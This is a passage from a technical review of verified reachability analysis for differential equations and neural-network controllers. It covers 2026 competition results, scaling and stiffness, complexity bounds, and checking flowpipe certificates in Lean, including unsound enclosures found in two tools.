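| Unicycle (4) | 8.0 | 11 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum (2) | 4.1 | 0.65 | violated | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network (4) | not proved | 67 | – | 825 |
| Attitude control (6) | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
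| Quadrotor (12) | 33 | 3,466 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, standard network (4) | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust network (4) | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | not proved | – | – | not proved |

immrax's times belong to a different problem, because its networks act continuously. On the single pendulum this reverses the verdict. With a control every 0.05 seconds, the other three tools prove that the pendulum is within the required range from 0.5 seconds on. With continuous control, a simulation from one corner of the starting set is still outside the range at that time. Sampling is part of how the machine works, so a checker has to model the period that the machine really uses. For attitude control, the results table of Sasaki and colleagues marks immrax's entry as falsified, while their text says that immrax verified the problem.

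No tool proved, for the full range of starting velocities, that the spacecraft in the docking problem keeps its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the nonlinear form of this limit, but the margin is also very thin. In the worst starting corner the speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2% fails. In CORA, the reachable set also grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting velocities was halved, which widens the initial margin to about 0.2 metres per second.

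In the remaining continuous-control problem, a cart has to balance a pole to within a thousandth of a unit after eight seconds. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds of motion includes 500 network evaluations. Only CORA succeeded. It took 227 seconds, with each starting range reduced to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach proved the property only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide. CROWN-Reach covered the full set by dividing it into 1,024 pieces, which took almost an hour. CORA took half a minute, but its arithmetic does not account for rounding.

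Three tools showed that the controller for the airplane, the other 12-variable plant, violates its specification. CORA and JuliaReach enclosed the violating run to rule out a simulation error.

The verdicts on the aircraft collision-avoidance problem are weaker evidence than they appear. The problem is a discrete-time map, and its specification covers every acceleration that the pilot may choose from a short list. The tools instead fixed one rule for the pilot, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest at each step. For a starting climb rate of −22.5, the system is safe under the first rule and unsafe under the second. Choosing the worst acceleration at each step also need not produce the worst sequence.

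The set of proved and unproved instances has hardly changed since 2025. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged all four tools' results repeatable, which means that rerunning the software gives the same answers but does not establish that those answers are proofs.

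### Training with reachable sets

The navigation problem has two networks for the same task: a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the standard network. For the robust one, each training update used a whole set of possible states instead of a single state. CORA verified the robust network about 180 times as fast as the standard one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 25 pieces for the robust network and 640 for the standard one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust network.

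Shen and Chou extend this idea with DiffReach, a tool that computes enclosures on a GPU, along with how they change when the network's weights change. The training loss can then include a penalty on the size of the reachable set as well as the usual prediction or tracking error. Training moves gradually to longer time spans and larger uncertainties, because penalizing large sets from the start can make training unstable.

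GPUs work best on arrays of fixed size, but a Taylor model usually has a varying number of terms. DiffReach therefore restricts it to one of two forms,

c + Az + I  or  c + Az + τ·Bz + I,

where z lists the state variables and time, τ is time within the step, and I is the remainder. For 72 state variables, the largest case that Shen and Chou report, A has 5,256 entries. A full set of quadratic terms would add about 194,000 coefficients. The saving has a price. At any fixed time both forms are linear in the starting state, so they can't represent a curved set such as the arc y = 1 − x². The remainder has to cover the bend.

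DiffReach checks each flow step as other Taylor-model tools do, by testing a guessed remainder, and uses CROWN for the networks. Shen and Chou also use DiffReach for planning. Their planner samples many action sequences, scores each by its task cost and a penalty on its reachable sets, and improves the best ones by gradient descent. They tested the planner on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, including runs on real hardware.

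The planner's predictive model is a discrete-time map, so its enclosures do not cover the motion between planning steps, although DiffReach can separately enclose the motion of a continuous plant under a low-level controller. A penalty only worsens a dangerous plan's score, so to guarantee safety, the program must still test the chosen plan's enclosure against the forbidden states.

### Wide sets and sharp switches

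Raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial cannot make it accurate beyond the Taylor series' radius of convergence, which is the distance from the expansion point to the function's nearest singularity in the complex plane. For tanh expanded around 0, the nearest singularities are at ±iπ/2, so the series diverges at real inputs beyond ±π/2 (about ±1.57), even though tanh is smooth on the whole real line.

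The Taylor series of a sharper function converges over a shorter distance. For example, a controller may blend two modes with a sigmoid gate σ(x/τ), which switches more abruptly as its temperature τ falls. Xie and Alanwar show that the series around a centre at distance m from the switching point converges out to √(m² + π²τ²). This radius is smallest at m = 0, where the controller switches modes, and is only 0.31 there when τ = 0.1.

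Some methods replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial, which approximates the function evenly across the whole interval instead of near its centre. The Chebyshev approximation converges on an interval of any width if the function has no singularity on that interval, and the degree it needs grows only in proportion to the width. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], a degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree is 1.3 times as wide.

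The sets remain polynomial zonotopes, and only the approximation of each nonlinear function changes. In closed-loop tests, this change alone turned some "not proved" verdicts into proofs. The two methods give identical results when the equations are polynomial, as they did in 280 paired runs. For functions such as sine, which have no singularities, the gain is only a constant factor. Splitting a wide set would also make each piece narrow enough for a Taylor polynomial, but it would require more runs.

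### When the plant is learned too

A network can also model the plant. In a neural differential equation, x' = N(x), the network N gives the rate of change and is trained to fit recorded motion. With the usual activations, N is Lipschitz, so each starting state has exactly one solution. But because the network now acts continuously, the program has to bound it inside the flow step. ReLU kinks therefore matter again, since methods that use higher derivatives need a smooth right-hand side.

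Linear bounds on a network N can make it possible to enclose solutions of x' = N(x). If the bounds show that N(x) lies within 0.01 of −x, a program can enclose x' = −x with a disturbance of at most 0.01, and the error never exceeds 0.01. If N(x) lies within 0.01 of +x instead, the error can reach 0.01·(eᵗ − 1), or about 1.5 at t = 5. In DiffReach, Shen and Chou combine CROWN's bounds with Taylor models to support neural differential equations. They note that another tool, GoTube, gives only statistical guarantees. All 12 competition problems have plants with explicit equations, so there is no comparable test of several tools on learned plants.

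The enclosure covers the learned equation, which may differ from the real plant, especially in states that were rare in the training data. A planner that searches widely may well reach such states. Shen and Chou represent uncertainty, including modelling error, as a small box around the starting state, but an error that acts throughout the motion has a different effect from a starting error. With x' = −x, a starting error of 0.01 dies away, while a constant error of 0.01 in the rate of change makes the error in x approach 0.01. A program can include a persistent error as a disturbance, but the user has to supply a bound on it, and a finite set of measurements cannot prove that bound without further assumptions about the plant.

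## How fast do cost and conservatism grow?

Enclosures take more computation when a system has more state variables. The controlled systems in the neural-network competition had at most 12, while a humanoid robot has more than 50. Long time spans, chaotic motion and stiffness also add computation. A stiff system mostly moves slowly but contains a very fast decay.

### The number of variables

A polynomial of degree at most k in n variables has up to C(n + k, k) terms, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 12 variables and degree 4, that is up to 1,820 terms. A humanoid with 27 joints has 54 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, not counting the position of its torso. A degree-4 polynomial in 54 variables has up to 424,270 terms. A Taylor model needs one polynomial per state variable, so the humanoid's has up to about 23 million coefficients. Multiplying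 two of these polynomials takes up to 6.2 million multiplications of coefficients, compared with about 20,000 for 12 variables.

Lower-degree polynomials take far less computation. With 54 variables, a polynomial has at most 1,540 terms at degree 2 and 55 at degree 1. For every problem it solved in the 2026 nonlinear competition, JuliaReach's team chose degree 1 in the starting state and degrees from 3 to 9 in time. The remainder then has to cover any bend in the set, but on these problems the team evidently found that less of a burden than extra terms.

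The amount of computation in CORA's basic method grows more slowly with the number of variables. A zonotope of order 20 in 54 variables has 1,080 generators, and moving them all takes about 3 million multiplications per step. The remainder bound uses up to 54³ (about 157,000) second derivatives, many of which are usually zero. A computer can handle this easily, but a wide set produces a large remainder, and the program may then have to split the set.

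Halving a box along every axis gives 2ⁿ pieces, which is 4,096 for 12 variables and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for 54. At a millisecond per piece, the larger number would take about 570,000 years. Finer splitting takes a lot of computation even in a few dimensions. For the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two variables, Zhang and Yap started from a box 0.2 wide and covered the final states after two time units to within 0.01, which took about 4,100 boxes and 34 seconds. Dividing each axis into 64 parts would give the same number of boxes, and doing so in 12 dimensions would give about 5 × 10²¹. Programs therefore try to split only the few axes that matter most.

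### Longer time spans

If f has Lipschitz constant L, two solutions that start a distance d apart are at most d·e^(Lt) apart at time t. This bound always grows, even for x' = −x, whose solutions approach each other like e^(−t). The logarithmic norm from Zhang and Yap's halting proof gives a better bound because it can be negative. Over a short time h, a small difference between two solutions changes by a factor of at most ‖I + hJ‖, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The logarithmic norm is the corresponding growth rate,

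μ(J) = lim (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0.

For the Euclidean norm, μ is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2. If μ never exceeds m in the region the solutions cross, the distance between them grows by a factor of at most e^(mt) over time t.

The sign of m determines whether errors accumulate. Suppose a program takes 1,000 steps of 0.1 and each step adds an error of at most Δ. If m is 0.5, the bound on the total error is about 10²³·Δ. If m is 0, it is 1,000·Δ. If m is −0.5, the total never exceeds 20.5·Δ, however many steps the program takes, because each old error shrinks by 5% per step. Systems with negative m are called contracting, and a program can in principle enclose their trajectories for any length of time.

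A contracting system may not look like one in Euclidean length. The damped spring x' = v, v' = −x − v has μ = 0, although all its solutions spiral in to rest. If we measure the difference between two solutions by the square root of V = x² + xv + v², then V' = −V, so the difference shrinks like e^(−t/2). After 20 time units, its Euclidean length is below a ten-thousandth of the original. If a program repeatedly enclosed the states in upright boxes, using very short steps, the wrapping effect would make the boxes about 200,000 times as wide in the same time.

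*Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that, at each step, uses CAPD to enclose the derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state. It then chooses a weighted measure of length under which these derivatives stretch differences between states as little as possible, and multiplies the radius of its enclosure by the largest possible stretching factor. The table gives the final volume of each enclosure divided by its starting volume. The last column shows results from the same program restricted to Euclidean length.

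| System (state variables) | Time span | Weighted length | Flow* | CAPD | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (4) | 20 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | failed |
| Biological model (7) | 4 | 71 | 272 | 4,300 | failed |
| Polynomial system (12) | 0.1 | 5.3 | 290 | 280 | 19 |
| Lorenz system (3) | 2 | 160,000 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 45,000 | 1.2 × 10²² |

Volumes exaggerate differences in high dimensions. In the 12-variable system, a ratio of 290 means each side grew only 1.6-fold on average. The weighted method was about ten times slower than CAPD, and Cyranka and colleagues found that it could do worse than CAPD and Flow* when the starting set was large. The table omits a ratio of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² for an oscillator with an external force. That ratio would make the enclosure much narrower than the gap between neighbouring double-precision numbers near 1, so the published volumes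 apparently leave out the uncertainty in the centre's position.

When m is positive, a higher-order method keeps down the number of steps. Zhang and Yap prove that a path built from Taylor polynomials of degree p stays within δ of the true solution up to time H if each step is no longer than

(mδ / (M(e^(mH) − 1)))^(1/p),

where M bounds the next Taylor coefficient, provided that the path's short steps also stay inside the region where these bounds hold. For m = 0.9 and H = 10, the factor e^(mH) − 1 is about 8,100. It makes the steps 8,100 times shorter at degree 1 but only 1.6 times shorter at degree 20. The higher degree does nothing to reduce the starting uncertainty, which may still grow by a factor of e^(mH).

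### Chaotic systems

An enclosure of the Lorenz system stays useful for longer when the program bounds the growth of errors more tightly. At the point (15, 15, 36), where Zhang and Yap start their test, the matrix J has a norm of about 22 and a logarithmic norm of about 2.1. If errors grew at a constant rate of 22, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ would reach size 1 in 1.7 time units. It would take 17.5 time units at a rate of 2.1, and 41 at the true long-run average rate of about 0.9.

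Each extra decimal digit extends this limit by about 2.6 time units, so following one exactly known starting point for 100 time units takes about 39 more digits than the user wants in the answer. The truncation error must also be correspondingly small, which high-order Taylor methods can provide.

Extra digits don't help if the starting state is uncertain. An uncertainty of a thousandth grows to 1 in under eight time units. The starting set can be split along the direction in which it stretches, but the number of pieces needed grows tenfold every 2.6 time units. Keeping every piece narrower than 1 for 100 time units would take about 10³⁶ pieces.

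The Lorenz system stretches a set of states but shrinks its volume. With the usual coefficients, the volume falls by a factor of about 700 billion over two time units. In Cyranka and colleagues' test over the same time span, the volume of CAPD's enclosure grew 45,000-fold. The true set becomes a thin, curved sheet, and a box around it can be almost entirely empty.

### Stiff systems

The Robertson reaction in the 2026 competition isolates the cost of stiffness, because it has only three variables and starts from a single point. Its equations are

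x' = −0.4x + βyz,  y' = 0.4x − βyz − γy²,  z' = γy².

The reaction starts at x = 1, y = z = 0 and runs for 40 seconds. After a brief initial rise, y settles near √(0.4/γ), where production and consumption balance. After a small disturbance, y returns to this balance at a rate of about 2γy, which is 40 per second for γ = 10³, 400 for γ = 10⁵ and 4,000 for γ = 10⁷, whereas x takes seconds to change noticeably.

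Geretti and colleagues asked each team to bring the final width of x + y + z below 10⁻⁵. Each table entry gives the number of steps, the computation time and this width.

| Tool | β = 10², γ = 10³ | β = 10³, γ = 10⁵ | β = 10³, γ = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 10,000; 111 s; 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 49,850; 450 s; 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 123,675; 594 s; 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CORA | 16,501; 151 s; 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 22,494; 239 s; 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 25,960; 310 s; 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
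| DynIbex | 13,949; 831 s; 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 114,836; 5,589 s; 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 147,066; 6,432 s; 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| JuliaReach | 33,430; 25 s; 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 170,575; 92 s; 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 320,181; 217 s; 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The number of steps rose about tenfold from the mildest case to the stiffest for three of the tools, but only by 57% for CORA. CORA solves a linear equation exactly within each step, apart from small numerical errors, so it probably handles most of the fast decay without shortening the step. DynIbex used an implicit Runge-Kutta formula, which lets an ordinary solver take long steps through a stiff problem. Its steps still averaged only 0.27 milliseconds in the stiffest case, because the box test before each step limits them to roughly the time scale of the decay. Tight tolerances shorten the steps further, which may be why the middle case needed almost as many steps as the stiffest. JuliaReach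 took the most steps and was still the fastest, although the accompanying text describes it as taking few steps and a long time to run.

KeYmaera X proved all three cases together in 0.2 seconds because x + y + z never changes. Adding the three equations cancels every term on the right, so the sum's rate of change is zero. The proof holds for any coefficients and for all time, and it needs no time steps. But it bounds only the sum, so it does not show how much x remains after 40 seconds, or even whether the reaction starts. Since the true sum is exactly 1, the width of a numerical tool's enclosure of the sum measures the tool's accumulated error.

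### Other smooth problems of 2026

In the traffic problem, five of the ten variables describe the car, and the other five describe the path it is meant to follow. A controller steers the car using slightly wrong measurements, while disturbances act on its steering and acceleration. The tools had to prove that the controls stay within their limits and that the car hits neither obstacles nor the edge of the road. CORA took 152 seconds and DynIbex took 573. JuliaReach took 32 seconds, but its proof covered only constant disturbances.

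The coupled Van der Pol problem has only four state variables but a large starting set. Two oscillators start with positions between 1.25 and 1.55, and the strength of the coupling between them can be anything from 1 to 3. The task is to prove that their velocities stay below 2.75 for seven time units. JuliaReach did so in 0.4 seconds. CORA took 571 seconds and split the starting set into 13 parts. Ariadne did not finish because it needed too many splits. DynIbex took 1,028 seconds and 363 runs but did not cover the full problem. Its runs started from five sets, each with one quantity fixed at an extreme value, out of the ten such faces of the five-dimensional starting box.

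PRoTECT took 338 seconds to find a separating function, but the function meets its conditions only to within 10⁻⁷. KeYmaera X certified a Taylor model for a simplified version with fixed coupling. This took 54 million proof steps for a tenth of a time unit, which shows how much the conserved sum sped up its Robertson proof.

The Laub–Loomis problem, a model of enzyme activity with seven variables, tests the effect of the starting set's size. All seven variables start within W of given values, and the run lasts 20 time units. The table gives each tool's computation time, followed by the final width of the fourth variable.

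| Tool | W = 0.01 | W = 0.05 | W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 s; 0.004 | 99 s; 0.029 | 299 s; 0.21 |
| CORA | 9.3 s; 0.004 | 17 s; 0.042 | 248 s; 0.060 |
| DynIbex | 12 s; 0.01 | 29 s; 0.40 | 1,820 s; 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 s; 0.003 | 0.7 s; 0.019 | 0.9 s; 0.031 |

With W = 0.1, the fourth variable starts with a width of 0.2. JuliaReach's enclosure shows that the true states end within a range of 0.031, so at least 98% of DynIbex's final width of 2.07 is conservatism, even though its team split the starting set into 64 pieces. The system's solutions converge, but an enclosure narrows only if the method adds less width at each step than the contraction removes. PRoTECT avoided time steps and proved safety for all time in 4.4 seconds at each size. It gives no final width because its separating function does not track the states over time.

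These times vary more between tools than between problems. JuliaReach was over a thousand times as fast as CORA on the coupled oscillators, so the number of variables alone is a poor guide to the run time of a nonlinear problem of this size. Experts tuned every tool for each problem, so an ordinary user might get much slower or looser results.

### Why linear systems scale further

The largest nonlinear problem in the competition, a power network, has 15 differential variables. In the linear volume of the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) report results for linear systems with up to 125,000 variables.

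For x' = Ax, the same matrix e^(At) maps every starting state to its state at time t. There is no linearization error to bound, so the program doesn't need to split a wide starting set. If the safety condition limits only one quantity a·x, the program also doesn't need to compute the whole reachable set. Since a·(e^(At)x) = ((e^(At))ᵀa)·x, it can compute the single vector (e^(At))ᵀa and find the largest value of its dot product with x over the starting set. Krylov methods approximate this vector from a, Aᵀa, (Aᵀ)²a and so on, without forming the full matrix exponential.

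The heat problem divides a block into small cells, and each cell exchanges heat with at most six neighbours, so each row of A has at most seven nonzero entries. For 125,000 cells, storing only the nonzero entries takes fewer than 900,000 numbers instead of 15.6 billion. CORA bounded the temperature at the centre in 3 seconds for 1,000 cells, 22 seconds for 8,000 and 1,193 seconds for 125,000. JuliaReach also bounded it for the two larger cases, but only at grid times. Neither tool has a result for a million cells.

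This problem is also easy because only one number is uncertain at the start, the temperature of a heated region. Every later temperature is proportional to it, so a single trajectory determines all the others. The clamped-beam problem is harder because the force on the beam can vary between 9,900 and 10,100 at any time, and the beam has very little damping. With 2,000 variables, CORA took 68 seconds for the varying force and 37 seconds for a constant one. JuliaReach took 869 seconds for the varying force and 4 seconds for the constant one.

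The competition also included random systems that the tools' developers had not seen. CORA solved all six, including one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, and chose its settings fully automatically. The organizers placed the unsafe states close to the reachable ones, so loose enclosures would have failed. But they gave every system eigenvalues with real parts between −5 and −1, which makes all solutions eventually approach each other, so the results are little evidence of how CORA would perform on large unstable systems.

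### Compared with an ordinary simulator

The documentation of MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics, reports 1.8 million steps per second for a humanoid on a 64-core processor. This is the total over many parallel simulations, or about 28,000 per second per core. In the Robertson tests, which have only three variables and no contacts, JuliaReach averaged at most 1,850 steps per second, CORA about 100 and DynIbex about 20. MuJoCo was at least ten times as fast per core on a much larger problem, though the comparison is rough because the computers and step lengths differ.

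Searching over a million candidate plans of 1,000 steps each would require a billion steps, which would take about nine minutes at the simulator's full speed and six days at JuliaReach's best Robertson speed. Counting steps undervalues an enclosure, because one flowpipe can cover a whole box of starting states.

Simulators can also gain speed by giving up accuracy. MuJoCo's documentation recommends reducing the solver's iterations in MJX-JAX, a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors, until the simulation is only just stable. It explains that accurate forces matter less in reinforcement learning, where engineers often add random variation to the physics anyway.

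### What complexity theory says

Complexity theorists usually fix the equation and ask how the computation grows with the number of correct digits. For Lipschitz equations the worst case is PSPACE, as in the complexity bound for dReal. *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete* (2010) proves that some easily computed equations reach this bound, answering a question Ko asked in 1983. The Lipschitz condition weakens the feedback in the equation, but the proof shows that even weak feedback can carry out any PSPACE computation. Without the condition, a unique solution can have arbitrarily high complexity, according to *Computational complexity of solving polynomial differential equations over unbounded domains* (2014).

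Linear equations can be hard to solve too. *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (Fono, Wedlich and colleagues, 2026) studies single linear equations with constant coefficients and an input signal u(t). It shows that a smooth, easily computed input can make the solution #P-complete, which means as hard to compute as the number of solutions of a logical formula. The only exceptions are degenerate equations whose solution is just a combination of u and its derivatives. The paper also shows that the solution is never harder than this for such inputs. Even y' = u can be this hard, because solving it means computing an integral, and Friedman had already shown that integrals of easily computed functions can be #P-complete.

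Polynomial differential equations are more manageable. In *The complexity of computing in continuous time*, Blanc and Bournez (2024) recount a proof that the computing time needed to solve one is polynomially related to the length of the solution curve. A Lorenz solution moves at a bounded speed, so its length grows at most in proportion to time. Following the solution from one exactly known starting point is therefore feasible for long times, which agrees with the estimate of 39 extra digits for 100 time units. Blanc and Bournez also give a similar result for memory, which they relate to the precision that a numerically stable equation requires.

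The PSPACE result implies that, unless P equals PSPACE, no program is fast on every Lipschitz equation, so an algorithm that always finishes, like Zhang and Yap's, must be very slow on some inputs. But the hard equations are artificial and encode a computation, whereas the Robertson, Van der Pol and Laub–Loomis equations are all polynomial. A safety check rarely needs many digits, since a gap of a few per cent between the flowpipe and the forbidden states is enough. And when a program covers every force within a range, as in the beam problem, it never has to integrate one particular signal to high precision. In practice, the main limits on enclosures are the width of the starting set and the number of variables, and these theorems do not measure the effect of either.

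## Can the enclosure software itself be trusted?

Comparing tools by speed and enclosure width means little if an enclosure misses a true solution. The theorems behind the methods rule this out for the algorithms, but a program implementing them may contain mistakes, and a wrong enclosure looks just like a correct one.

### How a sound method becomes an unsound program

Rounding is the most familiar source of error. Suppose a program works with three decimals and needs an upper bound on 1 − 1/3. It has to round 1/3 down to 0.333, which gives 1 − 0.333 = 0.667. If it rounds every intermediate result up instead, it gets 1 − 0.334 = 0.666, which is below the true value.

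A program may also rely on a remainder that it never properly checked. Suppose it encloses the solutions of x' = x² with starting states z from 1 to 5/4, using a step of 1/8 and the polynomial z + z²t. The polynomial's largest error is 0.036, so a remainder of ±0.03 is too small, and the remainder check would reveal this. If the program skips the check, or a bug makes the check pass, the enclosure leaves out some solutions.

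An enclosure can also fail if the program changes the time step after the check. For the same equation and starting states, the box [1, 1.6] passed the interval test for a step of 1/8. Suppose the program then lengthens the step to 1/4 to reach a requested end time but keeps the old box. The solution from 5/4 climbs to 1.82 during that step, which is outside the box. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees the box only for the step that was tested.

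Testing finds only some of these mistakes. On his web page for *A Rigorous ODE solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, Tucker acknowledges that it is difficult to verify that a program as large as his Lorenz solver is correct, and he offers a smaller program as a sanity check. The smaller program fills each starting rectangle with points, follows each point with an ordinary Runge-Kutta method until the point returns to the plane, and compares the results with the rigorous output. This check can reveal an enclosure that is clearly in the wrong place, but it can't reveal errors smaller than the Runge-Kutta method's own error or errors that affect only states between the sampled points. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) notes that Tucker found and fixed some bugs in his programs.

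### Checking the answer instead of the program

The same problem arises with SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula has a solution. The fastest solvers are too complicated to prove correct, so a solver that answers "no solution" also outputs a proof, which a separate, formally verified program checks. Qian and Platzer do the same for flowpipes and, to their knowledge, are the first to do so.

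The certificate lists, for each time step, the Taylor models and the sets of states on which they hold. For the first step of the Van der Pol oscillator, Ariadne's certificate contains the starting box [1.25, 1.55] × [2.35, 2.45], a step of about 0.02 and polynomials with remainders below 10⁻⁸. The checker confirms that the user's starting states lie in the first box and that the remainder passes the Picard check at every step. It also confirms that the states at the end of each step lie in the starting set for the next, and that every state in the flowpipe meets the user's safety condition. These checks don't depend on how the tool chose its steps or polynomials, so developers can keep changing the tool.

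The checker proves a formula in differential dynamic logic, or dL, a logic for reasoning about hybrid systems. In dL, [x' = f(x) & Q] S means that S holds after every stretch of motion that follows the equation and stays within Q. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the formula is

If a solution of the system x' = y, y' = (1 − x²)y − x starts at t = 0 with 5/4 ≤ x ≤ 31/20 and 47/20 ≤ y ≤ 49/20, then y stays below 11/4 up to and including t = 7.

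Schauder's fixed-point theorem usually justifies the remainder check, but it is not among the axioms of dL, so Qian and Platzer use a rule about boundaries instead. To prove that an error stays strictly inside an interval, the rule lets them assume that the error has not yet left the closed interval. This is valid because the error changes continuously and would have to reach an endpoint before leaving. At that moment the assumption would still hold, so the proof would place the error strictly inside the interval, which is a contradiction. The earlier remainder check for x' = x² satisfies the rule because the computed error lay strictly inside the guessed interval.

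Qian and Platzer prove that dL contains a proof for every flowpipe whose remainders pass the check with some margin, however small. A tool that performs the check correctly can therefore always support its answer with a proof.

### Seventeen certificates

Qian and Platzer took ten problems with polynomial equations from the past decade of ARCH competitions. They extracted 17 certificates: eight from Ariadne, five from JuliaReach and four from Flow*. Two of the problems yielded no certificates because Qian and Platzer found no settings that let any of the tools solve them. Their checker, written in the proof assistant Lean 4, proved all eight certificates from Ariadne (shown in the table) and rejected the other nine.

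| Problem | Steps | File size (MiB) | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 372 | 5.7 | 16 s |
| Coupled Van der Pol | 1,427 | 229 | 399 s |
| Laub–Loomis, W = 0.01 | 217 | 16 | 31 s |
| Laub–Loomis, W = 0.05 | 375 | 77 | 138 s |
| Laub–Loomis, W = 0.1 | 329 | 163 | 586 s |
| Robertson, γ = 10³ | 10,001 | 61 | 103 s |
| Robertson, γ = 10⁵ | 66,147 | 421 | 759 s |
| Robertson, γ = 10⁷ | 134,888 | 767 | 1,833 s |

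Checking time depends as much on the length of the polynomials as on the number of steps. The largest Laub–Loomis certificate has only 329 steps, but checking it took almost six times as long as checking the 10,001 steps of the mildest Robertson case. For the three Laub–Loomis problems, checking took between 1.3 and 2 times as long as Ariadne's computation in the 2026 competition, though on a different computer.

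In eight of the nine rejected certificates, the first step's remainder failed the Picard check. A correct enclosure can fail this check. In the example with z + z²t, a remainder of ±0.05 fails, although the true error never exceeds 0.036. But without the check the user has no proof that the enclosure is correct, and Qian and Platzer know of no other argument that would justify these enclosures. A rejection could also come from an error in the programs they wrote to extract the certificates, so they looked for wrong enclosures in the unmodified tools as well.

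The rejections also affect the competition results. JuliaReach's three Laub–Loomis certificates came from its 2026 competition settings, so no valid certificate supports its times of about a second on that problem. JuliaReach's enclosure was also the basis for the earlier estimate that at least 98% of DynIbex's final width at W = 0.1 was conservatism. With Ariadne's enclosure, whose settings did produce a valid certificate, the estimate is still about 90%.

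### Two wrong enclosures for x' = x²

Qian and Platzer tested Flow* with starting states from 7/8 to 9/8, order 2 and a single step of 1/1024. Flow* gave an upper bound of about 1.12623719 for the whole step, but the solution starting at 9/8 reaches 1.12623732 just before the end, which is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ outside the enclosure. When they set a safety limit of about 1.12623727, Flow* reported "safe", although the same solution exceeds the limit by 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, or about one part in 24 million.

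The test of JuliaReach called its validated integrator directly, with x(0) = 1 and an end time of 1/8. The exact answer is 8/7, about 1.14285714. The integrator completed five steps without a warning and returned an interval from 1.14285534 to 1.14285536. The true value lies above this interval by 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, about 76 times the interval's width. A user who judged accuracy by the width would not notice the error. The run used a loose tolerance of 10⁻³, which should widen an enclosure but not make it exclude the true value.

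Qian and Platzer do not identify the lines of code responsible. According to Geretti and colleagues, JuliaReach computes an ordinary Taylor solution, chooses a step from its last two coefficients and tests a remainder. If the test fails, the program enlarges the remainder or shortens the step. Once the test succeeds, it evaluates the solution at that step. This procedure is sound, so the fault is probably in the code that implements it. The counterexamples apply to one revision of Flow* and to version 0.10.2 of JuliaReach's Taylor-model package, and later versions may behave differently.

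Qian and Platzer stress that they did not set out to criticize the tools. The two gaps are tiny compared with the safety margins in most engineering problems. But a rigorous enclosure should leave no gap, and nobody has shown that these faults cannot cause larger gaps on other equations.

### What a Lean proof depends on

A theorem guarantees that if the Lean checker returns "true" for a certificate and a safety formula, the formula is valid. Lean's kernel, the small core that verifies every proof, checked this theorem once, so the user does not have to trust Ariadne or the certificate. Floating-point rounding does not undermine the guarantee, because the checker uses a library whose error bounds are proved in Lean.

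Lean still has to establish that the checker returns "true" for a particular file. Running hundreds of megabytes of data through the kernel would be far too slow, so Lean compiles the checker, runs it as an ordinary program and accepts the result as an extra axiom. The final proof thus depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Qian and Platzer disclose that they used AI tools to help implement the checkers. This matters less than it would for ordinary software, because the kernel verifies the soundness theorem regardless of who wrote the code.

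A proof assistant cannot check whether the formula expresses what the user wanted. For the coupled oscillators, Qian and Platzer list the condition min(y₁, y₂) < 2.75, which allows one velocity to exceed 2.75 as long as the other stays below it. A user who wants both velocities to stay below 2.75 needs the stronger condition max(y₁, y₂) < 2.75, which Ariadne's flowpipe may well satisfy too.

The certificates cover only polynomial equations without mode changes. They do not yet support CORA's zonotopes, DynIbex's Runge-Kutta steps, or models with sines or tanh networks.

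Qian and Platzer also built a checker in KeYmaera X, which constructs a full dL proof from a small set of axioms. It verified only the first ten steps of each Robertson certificate, in 459, 528 and 517 seconds. For most other problems, it could not finish even one step in a reasonable time. The Lean checker took about a hundredth of a second per Robertson step, making it roughly 4,000 times as fast. At the rate of those first ten steps, KeYmaera X would need five days to check the full certificate for the mildest case and 81 days for the stiffest. KeYmaera X seems to be slower mainly because it sends its arithmetic to general-purpose solvers (Z3 or Mathematica), which are slow at this kind of calculation with long lists of numbers.

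KeYmaera X had a bug in the 2026 competition, but unlike the fault in Flow*, it did not produce a false proof. Geretti and colleagues report that the developers introduced it while moving the program to a new version of its programming language. The proof of the traffic problem succeeded, but a final check showed that the proved statement was not identical to the original, so KeYmaera X reported no result.

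### Proving the solver correct

The other approach is to verify the solver itself, so that every answer it gives is correct. Immler did this in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Like DynIbex, his solver takes Runge-Kutta steps in affine arithmetic and accounts for rounding errors. It also computes Poincaré maps and their derivatives. The correctness theorem guarantees that any set the solver returns contains the true return point and derivative for every starting state, but not that the solver will return a set.

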